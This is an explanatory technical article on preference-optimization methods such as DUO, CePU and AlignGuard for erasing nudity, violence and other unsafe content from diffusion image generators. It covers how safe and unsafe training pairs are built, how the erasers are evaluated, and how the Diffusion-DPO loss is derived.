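# Preference-optimization objectives for removing unsafe content from image generators

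## Image generators, unsafe content and erasers that work through the prompt

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The widely used ones were trained on enormous collections of web images, and they learned to produce nudity, gore and hateful imagery along with harmless images. Preference optimization is a way to remove such content from a trained model. Developers show the model pairs of images, one safe and one unsafe, and adjust its weights to make the safe image more likely relative to the unsafe one.

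Preference learning trains a model on comparisons between two outputs instead of on single correct answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), developed for language models, does this without first building a separate model to score the outputs.

Most experiments in the field use Stable Diffusion, a family of generators whose weights anyone can download, or models derived from it. Earlier attempts to remove content from these models mostly changed how the model responds to a term such as "nudity". Some researchers turned to pairs of images because of the weaknesses of that approach.

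### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise a little at a time. To train one, developers take an image $x_0$ with its caption $c$, pick a timestep $t$ at random, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. At small $t$ the image is slightly grainy; at the last timestep, $T$, practically nothing but noise remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image, the timestep and the caption, and outputs a guess at the noise. Training minimizes the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, timesteps and draws of noise:

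$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|_2^2$$

Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* that a network which predicts noise well has also learned in which direction a noisy image becomes more probable. The noise-prediction error can therefore later stand in for how improbable a given image is under the model.

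Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes a portion, and repeats. Ordinary models take 50 to 100 such steps, while few-step models, which developers distil from ordinary ones for speed, take two to eight (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). A random seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt and seed normally give the same picture. Researchers can therefore compare individual images from before and after a change to the model. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end. Some generators differ slightly from this method, such as FLUX.1, which was trained with a related objective called flow matching (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Alignment Backfires*).

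The prompt's text enters the network only through its cross-attention layers. A text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors, one per token (a word or piece of a word). Each cross-attention layer then multiplies each vector by two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, to produce a key and a value. Each region of the half-finished image supplies a query, and the match between the query and the keys determines how much of each token's value flows into that region. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, compared two similar car pictures made from different prompts. The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt contained the word "car". Self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another, contributed to the car's features either way.

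To make pictures follow the prompt more closely, generators use classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$ greater than 1:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big)$$

A common guidance scale is 7.5. A negative prompt uses the same arithmetic. The user puts unwanted words where the empty prompt would go, and each step moves the image towards the prompt and away from those words. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the next user can leave the negative prompt out.

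Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without retraining all its weights. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ of size $m \times n$ and learns two thin matrices, $B$ ($m \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times n$), so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank $r$ of 4, this requires training 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Developers can add the product $BA$ to $W$ afterwards, so that generation needs no extra computation, or keep it as a separate file that they can attach, detach or merge with others.

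### Where the unsafe content comes from, and why filters fail

LAION-5B, the best-known public training set, holds about five billion captioned images crawled from the web, too many to check by hand. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *AlignGuard* that unsafe and even illegal images remain in such data despite filtering.

Stable Diffusion's developers filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0 and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues then tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, often without asking for them. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts and version 2.0 produced 417, a reduction of a little under half. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) observe in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*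 that removing one kind of undesired content from the data can expose another, and that removing toxic content can introduce new biases.

Filtering the output takes far less work than changing the model's weights. The first Stable Diffusion shipped with a checker that returns a black image when it detects nudity. But the code and weights are public, so anyone who runs the model on their own machine can delete the checker. Filters also block harmless pictures by mistake. A company that keeps its model behind a web service can accept those mistakes and keep its filter on, so the case for changing the weights is strongest for models that developers intend to release.

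### Three erasers that work through words

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, needs only the name of the concept. Training keeps a frozen copy of the original model, $\theta^*$, and runs it twice on a partly denoised image, with the word and without it. The difference between the two predictions is the push that the word gives to the picture. ESD then trains the new model to answer the word with the opposite push:

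$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big)$$

In effect this builds a negative prompt into the weights. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits artists' names, while ESD-u changes the other layers and suits nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD-u cut the 796 images to 134. Raising the strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity erased from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects from 7% to 34%. In one of the later, harder tests, Patel and colleagues applied ESD-u to DreamShaper-V8-LCM, a four-step model, and used six sets of prompts chosen to provoke nudity. Detections of exposed body parts fell from 3,120 to 648.

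Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no gradual training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues treat erasure as a least-squares problem on the cross-attention matrices. Take a list $E$ of text vectors to edit and a list $P$ to preserve, and find the new matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|_2^2$$

For nudity, the target $v_i^*$ is the old matrix's output for an empty prompt, so the word loses its specific meaning. The problem has an exact solution that takes less than a minute to compute. UCE works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections (*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, 2026), which helps explain why it is still a standard baseline. It was the weaker of the two on DreamShaper-V8-LCM, where 922 of the 3,120 detections remained.

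Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced SPM in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*. It adds a tiny adapter to each layer, in effect a LoRA of rank 1. The layer's output becomes $Wx + (v_{reg}^\top x)\,v_{sig}$, where $v_{sig}$ is the erasing signal and $v_{reg}$ sets its strength. The erasing loss resembles ESD's. A second loss keeps the output steady for other concepts, which are sampled more often the further they lie from the target in the text encoder's space. During generation, a gate scales the adapter by either the prompt's similarity to the concept's name or the fraction of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. The token fraction is included because similarity can be low even when the prompt names the concept. A long prompt asking for a night sky "in the style of Van Gogh" scored only 0.46 for similarity to "Van Gogh". The adapters transfer to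 related models without retraining. Park and colleagues took SPM as the standard to match for preserving unrelated images.

### The objection: erasing a word leaves the picture

Park and colleagues call these methods prompt-based and think it is a mistake to target the words of a prompt. After "nudity" is erased, a user can still write "naked", "erotic" or "sexual", or use indirect phrasings that nobody can list in advance. The model stops responding to the erased word, but the visual features that make up the unsafe picture are still in the network, and other words can reach them.

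The mechanics of these methods support the objection to different degrees. UCE edits only the two matrices that translate text, and its second sum protects everything on the list $P$. When a prompt avoids the concept's name, SPM's gate depends only on the similarity score. The objection applies less strongly to ESD-u, which changes layers that receive no text input, although its training signal still comes from a word.

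Measurements are consistent with this. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) tested the erasers on terms related to nudity, generating 500 images per term and using a vision-language model to judge them. On average, nudity appeared in 29.6% of images with UCE, 10.0% with ESD and 18.8% with SAFREE, a method that acts during generation and needs no training.

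Earlier evidence partly counters this objection. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and then prompted for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the erased models drew it in 38 on average. They took this spread to synonyms as a sign that the method responds to meaning, but the tower still appeared about half as often as before. The I2P result is also mixed. Many of those prompts never mention nudity, and ESD-u still removed most of it, but 134 images got through. The objection is therefore partly right, because erasing a word affects related words unevenly and the developer has little control over how far the effect spreads. Park and colleagues concluded that the model should forget the unsafe image itself.

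### Measuring what went and what stayed

Nearly every paper measures nudity with NudeNet, an automatic detector that labels body parts. Its counts depend on which labels the researchers include. Park and colleagues used four, while the ESD experiments used nine. NudeNet also makes mistakes. For *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), five PhD students labelled 1,000 images per method without knowing which method had made them. NudeNet flagged 29.7% of the images for one safeguard and 16.9% for another, while the students flagged 44.1% and 15.3%. But in each head-to-head comparison, the same method did better on both NudeNet's labels and the students', so NudeNet's rankings deserve more trust than its percentages.

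Inappropriate probability, which covers more kinds of harm, is the share of images from unsafe prompts that NudeNet or a second classifier, Q16, flags as unsafe. Q16 detects offensive or threatening content in general and tends to over-flag. Liu and colleagues measured 0.06 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with harmless captions, so a score of 0.07 is about as low as the measure can usefully go.

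"Defense success rate" has two meanings. Park and colleagues use it for the share of attack outputs that a judge classifies as free of the unsafe content, while Patel and colleagues use it for the percentage drop in NudeNet detections from the original model. If the original model gives 40 unsafe images in 100, each with one detection, and the fine-tuned model gives 10 such images, the rate is 90% under the first definition and 75% under the second. The judge can also differ within the first definition. For violence, Park and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o, while *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used Q16 on models trained with the same method.

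None of this shows what else the model lost. LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, compares outputs before and after erasure from the same prompt and starting noise. A score of zero means the images are identical. Some papers report 1 − LPIPS as "prior preservation". LPIPS measures any visible change, good or bad. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 artists from Stable Diffusion, LPIPS reached 0.30, although the pictures still matched their prompts nearly as well as before.

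The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. CLIP is a network trained on images with their captions, and the score is the cosine similarity between its vectors for the picture and the prompt. Some papers multiply it by 100. A high score doesn't guarantee a good-looking picture, but together with LPIPS it helps separate harmless change from damage. In tests by Patel and colleagues on the four-step model SD-Turbo, ESD-u removed 96% of NudeNet detections, more than some preference methods did. But LPIPS on harmless prompts was 0.48 and the CLIP score fell from 0.313 to 0.259, which means that much of the reduction in detections came from damage to the model.

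Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares whole sets of images. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a vector, and FID measures the gap between the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of real ($r$) and generated ($g$) pictures:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, but scores are comparable only within one set-up. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores about 14 on 30,000 COCO captions, while Liu and colleagues report about 70 for unmodified version 1.5 on 3,000 captions. *M3-Score* (2026) recounts that FID can also contradict human judges and even improve when images are distorted. CLIP Maximum Mean Discrepancy (CMMD), a newer alternative, replaces Inception's vectors with CLIP's and compares the two sets through the similarities within and between them, without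 reducing each set to a mean and a covariance. It needs fewer images and gives more consistent results, but it inherits CLIP's weaknesses in specialized fields such as medical imaging.

Researchers usually compute all the set-level scores on COCO captions, which seldom come near the erased concept, so content close to it goes largely untested. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a separate measure for harmless things that often appear with the erased concept. A prompt that looks safe with one starting noise seed may produce unsafe content with another, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) calls for tests that vary both the prompt and the seed.

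### What an attacker needs

Attacks that recover erased content are of two kinds, depending on the access they need. Prompt-only attacks, such as Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt, need only to submit text to the erased model, while Concept Inversion needs the full weights. A web service that keeps its weights private is therefore exposed only to prompt-only attacks, while an open release is exposed to both kinds. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless pictures can also bring erased content back, so open models are at risk even without an attacker.

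## Building pairs of safe and unsafe images

To make a model forget an unsafe picture, rather than a word, a developer has to show it which part of the picture is unsafe. Park and colleagues use the example of a picture of a naked woman in a forest. If training only pushes the model away from this picture, nothing indicates that it should remove the nudity rather than the woman, the forest or the photographic look, and the model may get worse at drawing women and forests too.

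The noise-prediction error is a single number for the whole image. Pushing the model away from an image means changing the weights to increase this error, and forgetting how to generate trees increases it just as well as forgetting how to generate nudity.

A second image removes much of the ambiguity. Suppose the developer adds an image of the same woman in the same forest, now dressed, and trains the model to lower its error on this image while raising its error on the first. The two updates roughly cancel where the images match, such as on the trees, and reinforce each other where they differ. Researchers call the safe image the preferred image and the unsafe one the dispreferred image.

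Photographs of the same scene with and without unsafe content are rare, so researchers make the safe image with a generator or an editing model, and usually make the unsafe one this way too. Their methods differ mainly in how much the two images differ apart from the unsafe content.

### Changing a word in the prompt

The simplest method is to replace the unsafe word in the prompt with a safe one and generate the image again. But a prompt doesn't specify most of an image's details, so replacing "naked" with "dressed" can change the pose, the background and the person along with the clothing. The pair is then nearly as ambiguous as the single image was. Park and colleagues illustrate this problem with example images, but they didn't train a model on pairs made this way, so they didn't measure how much harm the mismatch does.

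A safe prompt can also produce an unsafe picture. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) examined prompts from Lexica, a collection of user-written prompts, and found some in which the user had added "with clothes". Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 still drew nude women for one of these, because it also named Milo Manara, an artist known for erotic work, and *Gullivera*, an erotic graphic novel that he illustrated. The newer Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) consistently drew safe images. A developer who uses the older models and assumes that a safe prompt yields a safe image may end up with nudity in both images of a pair.

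### DUO's recipe: editing with SDEdit

Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), the method of Park and colleagues, makes the safe image out of the unsafe one. It uses SDEdit, an editing technique from 2021 that adds noise to an existing picture and then removes it under a different prompt. The recipe for nudity has four steps:

1. Generate an unsafe image $x_0^-$ from the one-word prompt "naked", with a guidance scale of 7.5.
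2. Add noise to it up to three quarters of the schedule, $t = 0.75T$, which gives the noisy image $x_t^-$.
3. Denoise from that point with "dressed" as the prompt and "naked" as the negative prompt, again at 7.5. The result is the safe image $x_0^+$.
4. Run NudeNet on both images. If it finds no nudity in the first, or some in the second, generate again.

In the third step, each noise estimate combines two predictions:

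$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \text{naked}) + 7.5\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \text{dressed}) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \text{naked})\big)$$

The picture therefore moves towards "dressed" and away from "naked" at every step. It keeps its layout because denoising starts from a partly noised version of the original. The noise destroys fine detail but leaves coarse features, so the new figure tends to stand where the old one stood. Too little noise would leave the nudity in place. Full noise would erase the original completely, and the method would then be equivalent to changing a word in the prompt.

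Park and colleagues made 256 images this way for nudity and used them to train Stable Diffusion 1.4. For violence, they split the concept into blood, suffering, guns and horror, with 64 images for each. They paired "a man, bleeding" with "a man, in comfort", "a man, suffering" with "a man, enjoying", "a man, with a gun" with "a man, with peace", and "horror" with "comfort". These are looser opposites than "naked" and "dressed", because it's much less clear what "comfort" should do to a picture of "horror" than what a dressed version of a naked figure should look like. The recipe also includes no detector check for the violence pairs. Park and colleagues found training on violence less stable than training on nudity, and say that the link between the character of the pairs and the stability of training still needs study.

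They also tested how many pairs the method needs by training models to stop generating nudity with between 1 and 1,024 pairs. They then attacked the models with Ring-A-Bell, which searches for prompts that bring the erased content back. More pairs clearly improved the defense up to about 64, but beyond that the trade-off between defense and preserving other content hardly changed. All the pairs came from the same two words, so those beyond the first 64 may have added little variety. A developer can make enough pairs for nudity in an afternoon, but a concept that takes many visual forms could need more pairs and more varied prompts.

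### How strong the edit should be

Patel and colleagues used the same technique for CePU, their preference method for few-step models, with an edit strength of 0.6 instead of 0.75. Their prompts describe whole scenes. One of the 800 unsafe prompts for nudity is "A contemplative naked person sitting on a rooftop in the afternoon", and its safe partner is the same sentence without "naked". To stop a model from generating a celebrity's face, they used 64 prompts per person. In a prompt for a studio headshot of Angelina Jolie, for example, they replaced her name with "a woman".

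They then varied the edit strength and measured how many exposed body parts NudeNet found in images generated from the I2P prompts, and how far harmless images drifted from the original model's, by LPIPS. Neither changed much, so developers don't have to tune the strength for each concept. But this result casts some doubt on the argument for SDEdit. A stronger edit keeps less of the original image, so if a close match within each pair were essential, results should get worse as the strength increases. One possible explanation is that the prompts for each pair already share a person, an activity and a place, so the two images stay alike even after a strong edit. CePU also has a separate retention term that protects harmless content, which may make up for a poorer match.

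Patel and colleagues trained every preference method in their comparison, including DUO and AlignGuard, on the same pairs. This makes the comparison of losses fair, but it can't show which method's way of building pairs is best.

Making a pair takes little compute because the unsafe image is generated in full, but the edit repeats only part of the denoising schedule. With 50 denoising steps and an edit strength of 0.6, the pair takes 50 + 30 = 80 steps.

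### CoProV2: rewriting whole captions

For AlignGuard, Liu and colleagues needed pairs covering more than nudity, so they built CoProV2, a dataset that covers 723 harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The concepts come from an earlier collection, CoPro, whose prompts often failed to produce unsafe images. Classifiers flagged only 23% of the images from CoPro's prompts, compared with 43% for CoProV2.

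Liu and colleagues built the image pairs automatically. They gave a language model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, a concept such as "gun" and had it write captions of up to 15 words that contained the concept. Their instructions included examples of acceptable captions, such as a gun next to a puddle of blood, and unacceptable ones, such as children playing with toy guns. A second instruction had the language model rewrite each caption to remove anything harmful. The image generator they wanted to make safe then generated an image from each caption. They produced 23,690 pairs of prompts, about 33 per concept, and used 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

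CoProV2 has no editing step connecting the two pictures, so any likeness has to come from the captions. This makes it similar to the word-swapping that Park and colleagues rejected, although a full sentence fixes more of the scene than a single word does. Liu and colleagues describe the rewriting as making minimal changes, but in their supplement they instruct the language model to turn the caption into "a very positive statement" and allow the result to be the opposite of the original. A caption about two men fighting in an alley could become one about two friends embracing in a garden, and the resulting pictures would differ in nearly everything.

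Many of the pairs may also lack an unsafe image. Classifiers flagged 51% of the images that unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the unsafe test prompts, and 49% for SDXL. Liu and colleagues describe no step that removes pairs in which the image from the unsafe prompt is harmless. Training on such a pair pushes the model away from a harmless image. The classifiers may miss some unsafe images, so the true share of these pairs is unknown.

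AlignGuard still works well on the models its developers tested. In the examples they chose to print, the retrained models kept much of the original layout, including a man's pose in an image from the "shocking" category. Training on many varied pairs may average out the accidental differences between the two pictures in each pair, but nobody has tested this by training one model on loosely matched pairs and another on closely matched pairs.

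### What the preferred image should show

When developers train a language model to be safe, the preferred answer to a harmful request is usually a refusal. An image generator could learn something similar, such as returning a blank picture. Liu and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In one version the preferred image was completely black, and in another it was the unsafe output with a warning sign over it.

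| Preferred image | Inappropriate probability (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.51 | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| Black image | 0.21 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Warning sign | 0.16 | 70.0 | 33.1 |
| Paired safe image | 0.07 | 71.0 | 32.3 |

The black image did worst on every measure, as the ambiguity argument predicts. It shares nothing with the unsafe image, so the two differ in people, places and photographic style as well as in harmful content, and the quality of ordinary images fell. The warning sign's results are harder to explain, because it preserved ordinary images slightly better than the paired safe image did but left more than twice as much unsafe content. The paired image's safety advantage over the warning sign depends on AlignGuard's loss, which trains on the safe prompt as well as the unsafe one. Without the safe-prompt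 half of the loss, the two tie on safety.

*SafeGen* (2024) aims to prevent an image generator from producing sexually explicit images, whatever the prompt says. It changes only the self-attention layers, which receive no text. The README of its official code, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, describes the training data as triplets of images without text. According to Park and colleagues, SafeGen uses ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to produce a blurred version of each unsafe image.

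DUO's training only makes the dressed figure more likely relative to the naked one, without setting a single correct output. Park and colleagues argue that their pairs single out the unsafe features more precisely, and that training on blurred pictures could damage the model's ability to draw sharp ones. The worry is reasonable, but they didn't include SafeGen in their experiments, so their results don't show whether the damage occurs.

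### Whether more pairs help

Liu and colleagues also retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on random portions of CoProV2. They report that performance fell as the dataset got smaller and conclude that AlignGuard benefits most from large datasets, but their numbers don't show a steady trend.

| Share of CoProV2 | Inappropriate probability | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 72.9 | 27.3 |
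| 25% | 0.16 | 71.9 | 27.3 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 72.8 | 27.2 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 71.0 | 32.3 |

The full dataset gave the best result on all three measures, but the model trained on a tenth of the data produced less unsafe content than the models trained on a quarter or a half. The CLIP score stays near 27 while the data grows fivefold, then jumps by five points when the data doubles, which is not how gradual learning from more examples would normally look. Chance differences between training runs or different settings for the full run could explain some of this. Liu and colleagues report one figure for each size, with no repeats, so there is no way to tell.

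The test therefore supports using the whole dataset if it is available, but not the claim that a larger one would do better. It doesn't contradict DUO's finding that 64 pairs were enough, because even a tenth of the training pairs is about 1,600, spread over seven categories.

### Changing one detail of a real photograph

Image-editing models have improved since DUO appeared and can now change a single object on instruction. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) used one to build pairs of images that differ only in what makes one of them unsafe under a written policy. They started with existing unsafe images, each with a note explaining what was wrong with it, and edited them to be safe. They did not edit safe images to be unsafe because there are many ways to do that, whereas making an unsafe image safe usually means changing one thing, such as blood or a weapon.

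For each image, GPT-4o wrote a short edit instruction, and the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext carried it out four times with different seeds. GPT-4o then answered about five yes-or-no questions on each result, some about the detail that should have changed and others about what should have stayed the same. One picture failed this check because the editor had altered a flag for no reason. If all four attempts failed, the program tried again with a new instruction, up to three times in total.

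The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by hand, leaving about 22 usable edits per 100 attempts. The final dataset has 1,510 pairs in nine categories and took about three days to make on four A100 GPUs.

Patel and colleagues cite this work as a better way of building preference pairs for removing concepts. Helbling and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could tell the two images of a pair apart, and they trained small classifiers, but they did not train an image generator. The classifier experiment offers some indirect support for close matching. With 2 to 32 examples per class, classifiers that also received the edited safe images did better on new photographs than those trained on ordinary unpaired examples, though part of that gain may come from having more training images.

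DUO's and CePU's pairs come from the generator being repaired, so they resemble images it would actually produce. Pairs made by altering web photographs with a different model may differ in style from the generator's own output, so what it learns from them might transfer less well.

Researchers have already fine-tuned generators on precisely matched pairs for one narrow kind of harm, offensive writing inside images. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* covers slurs, insults and sexual terms, and its training set gives each unsafe prompt two images that differ only in the writing. Text suits this approach because a program can change a word on a sign without altering the rest of the scene.

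### What the filters let through

DUO uses NudeNet both to select the training pairs and to score the finished model. If NudeNet misses nudity in a supposedly safe image, that image enters the training set as an example of what the model should draw. If the model then produces similar images, NudeNet is likely to miss the nudity in those too, inflating the defense success rate.

The choice of labels also affects which images count as safe. When Park and colleagues scored their models, they counted exposed female breasts, male and female genitals and the anus, but not exposed buttocks, which Patel and colleagues did count. If the filter for the training pairs used the same four labels, an image of a naked figure seen from behind could have served as the safe half of a pair. A second detector or a person checking a sample of the pairs would catch some of these cases, and one person could check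 all 256 pairs.

CePU's nudity prompts carry a related risk, because the safe version only drops the unsafe word and doesn't ask for clothes. Patel and colleagues observe that few-step models sometimes generate unsafe content when the prompt doesn't mention it. Checking the safe image in each pair is therefore at least as important for these models as it was for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Other categories lack a dependable detector. Helbling and colleagues gave eight vision-language models an image and the full policy and asked whether the image violated it. None exceeded 76% accuracy on their pairs, and GPT-4o scored 63%, where guessing would score 50%. The most common mistake was to call both images safe, so a developer who used such a model to filter pairs for hate or harassment would keep many pairs whose preferred image is unsafe. These pairs are deliberately difficult, but a careful developer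 also aims for pairs this closely matched. The developer could instead ask concrete questions, such as whether the picture contains a knife, so that the model doesn't have to judge safety. However, nearly a quarter of the edits that passed this kind of check failed human review.

### What a model's own pictures leave out

When a model generates its own training pairs, they are limited to what its developers ask it to draw. The prompt "naked" produces whatever the model most readily associates with that word. DUO's violence prompts mention only men, except for "horror", which mentions no one. DUO's nudity pairs would include drawings in the style of an erotic comic artist only by chance, yet the Lexica prompts show that naming an artist is one way users get nudity out of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

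Unlearning can generalize beyond the training images. AlignGuard trained on captions written by a language model, but it also reduced unsafe output on two sets of prompts written by people. This generalization does not seem to extend to offensive text within images. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* found that existing methods for visual content fail to stop such text and badly damage harmless text.

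Some harm depends on how the parts of a scene relate to each other. Liu and colleagues give the example of a knife, which is harmless in a kitchen but threatening in a scene of harassment. A pair that only removes the knife may teach the model that knives are unsafe. To teach the difference, the safe image would have to keep the knife and change the situation around it. Neither DUO's nor CoProV2's automatic method does this deliberately. A few targets, such as ordinary objects, have no obvious safe counterpart.

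Park and colleagues also note that training may degrade images of harmless things that closely resemble the unsafe content, because the pairs don't train the model to distinguish the two. They suggest adding pairs that include these look-alikes, but leave that for future work.

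## Turning pairs into a training loss for diffusion models

To train on a pair of images, a developer needs a loss, a number that falls as the model comes to favor the safe image over the unsafe one. Most preference-based erasers use or adapt the loss of Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues published in 2023 to make generated pictures more appealing to people. It builds on *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which derived a similar loss for language models. The language-model version needs the probability that a model assigns to a given output. A diffusion model can't compute that probability, so the image version takes several extra steps.

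### From a preference to a reward

Suppose every image $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, a number for how desirable it is. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two rewards into the probability that a judge prefers one image to the other:

$$p(x^+ \succ x^-) = \frac{e^{r(x^+)}}{e^{r(x^+)} + e^{r(x^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it.

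Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate network to predict the reward from people's choices and then used reinforcement learning to make the main model score well on it. The reinforcement-learning stage solves

$$\max_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model being trained and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the original. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log (p_\theta(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x))$ over images generated by $p_\theta$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Without this penalty, the model could learn to generate the same high-scoring image repeatedly, or to generate images on which the reward network is unreliable. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the reward must increase to offset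 a given increase in divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} - \frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution that combines the reference model with the reward:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimize equals $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*) - \log Z$. Training can't change $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is $p^*$.

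To see the effect of $\beta$, suppose the reference model answers a prompt with one of only two pictures, each half the time, and the safe picture has a reward of 1 and the unsafe one a reward of 0. At $\beta = 1$, the best model draws the safe picture 73% of the time. This rises to 98% at $\beta = 0.25$ and falls to 56% at $\beta = 4$, because the penalty for leaving the reference model then outweighs most of the reward.

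### Removing the reward network

Rafailov and colleagues ran the solution backwards. If a reward determines the best model, then a model also determines the reward for which it would be the best:

$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta \log Z$$

Nobody can compute $Z$, which is a sum over every possible image. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta \log Z$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, the negative log of the probability that the preferred output wins:

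$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-)}\right)\right]$$

Training therefore needs only the pairs and the two models. $Z$ depends on the prompt, so it cancels only if both images in a pair have the same prompt. Patel and colleagues use the unsafe prompt for both, because that is the prompt for which the unsafe image would appear.

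### From an image to a denoising path

A language model builds its answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of these probabilities. A diffusion model reaches an image $x_0$ through a series of noisier versions $x_T, \dots, x_1$, and many such series can end in the same image. Computing the probability of $x_0$ would require summing over all of them, which is infeasible.

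Wallace and colleagues moved the reward from the finished image to the whole path $x_{0:T}$. The derivation above then gives the same loss, with path probabilities in place of image probabilities. A path probability is manageable because it is a product of single-step probabilities, $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)$, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting noise is equally likely under both models, so its term cancels.

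The loss now contains an average over the denoising paths by which the model could have arrived at each training image, and there is no practical way to sample those paths. The next step, which *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) also writes out, is to replace them with noising paths, made by adding noise to the finished image as in ordinary training. This approximation is best when the model's denoising closely reverses the noising.

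That still leaves a sum over all $T$ timesteps inside the sigmoid $\sigma$. Stable Diffusion has 1,000 timesteps, so a single update on one pair would require thousands of network evaluations. Jensen's inequality makes a simpler update possible. It states that for a function that curves upwards, such as $-\log \sigma(u)$, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values. If two timesteps contribute 0 and 2, the loss at their average, 1, is 0.313, while the average of their separate losses, 0.693 and 0.127, is 0.410. Moving the average outside the sigmoid therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, which the program can estimate from one random timestep per pair.

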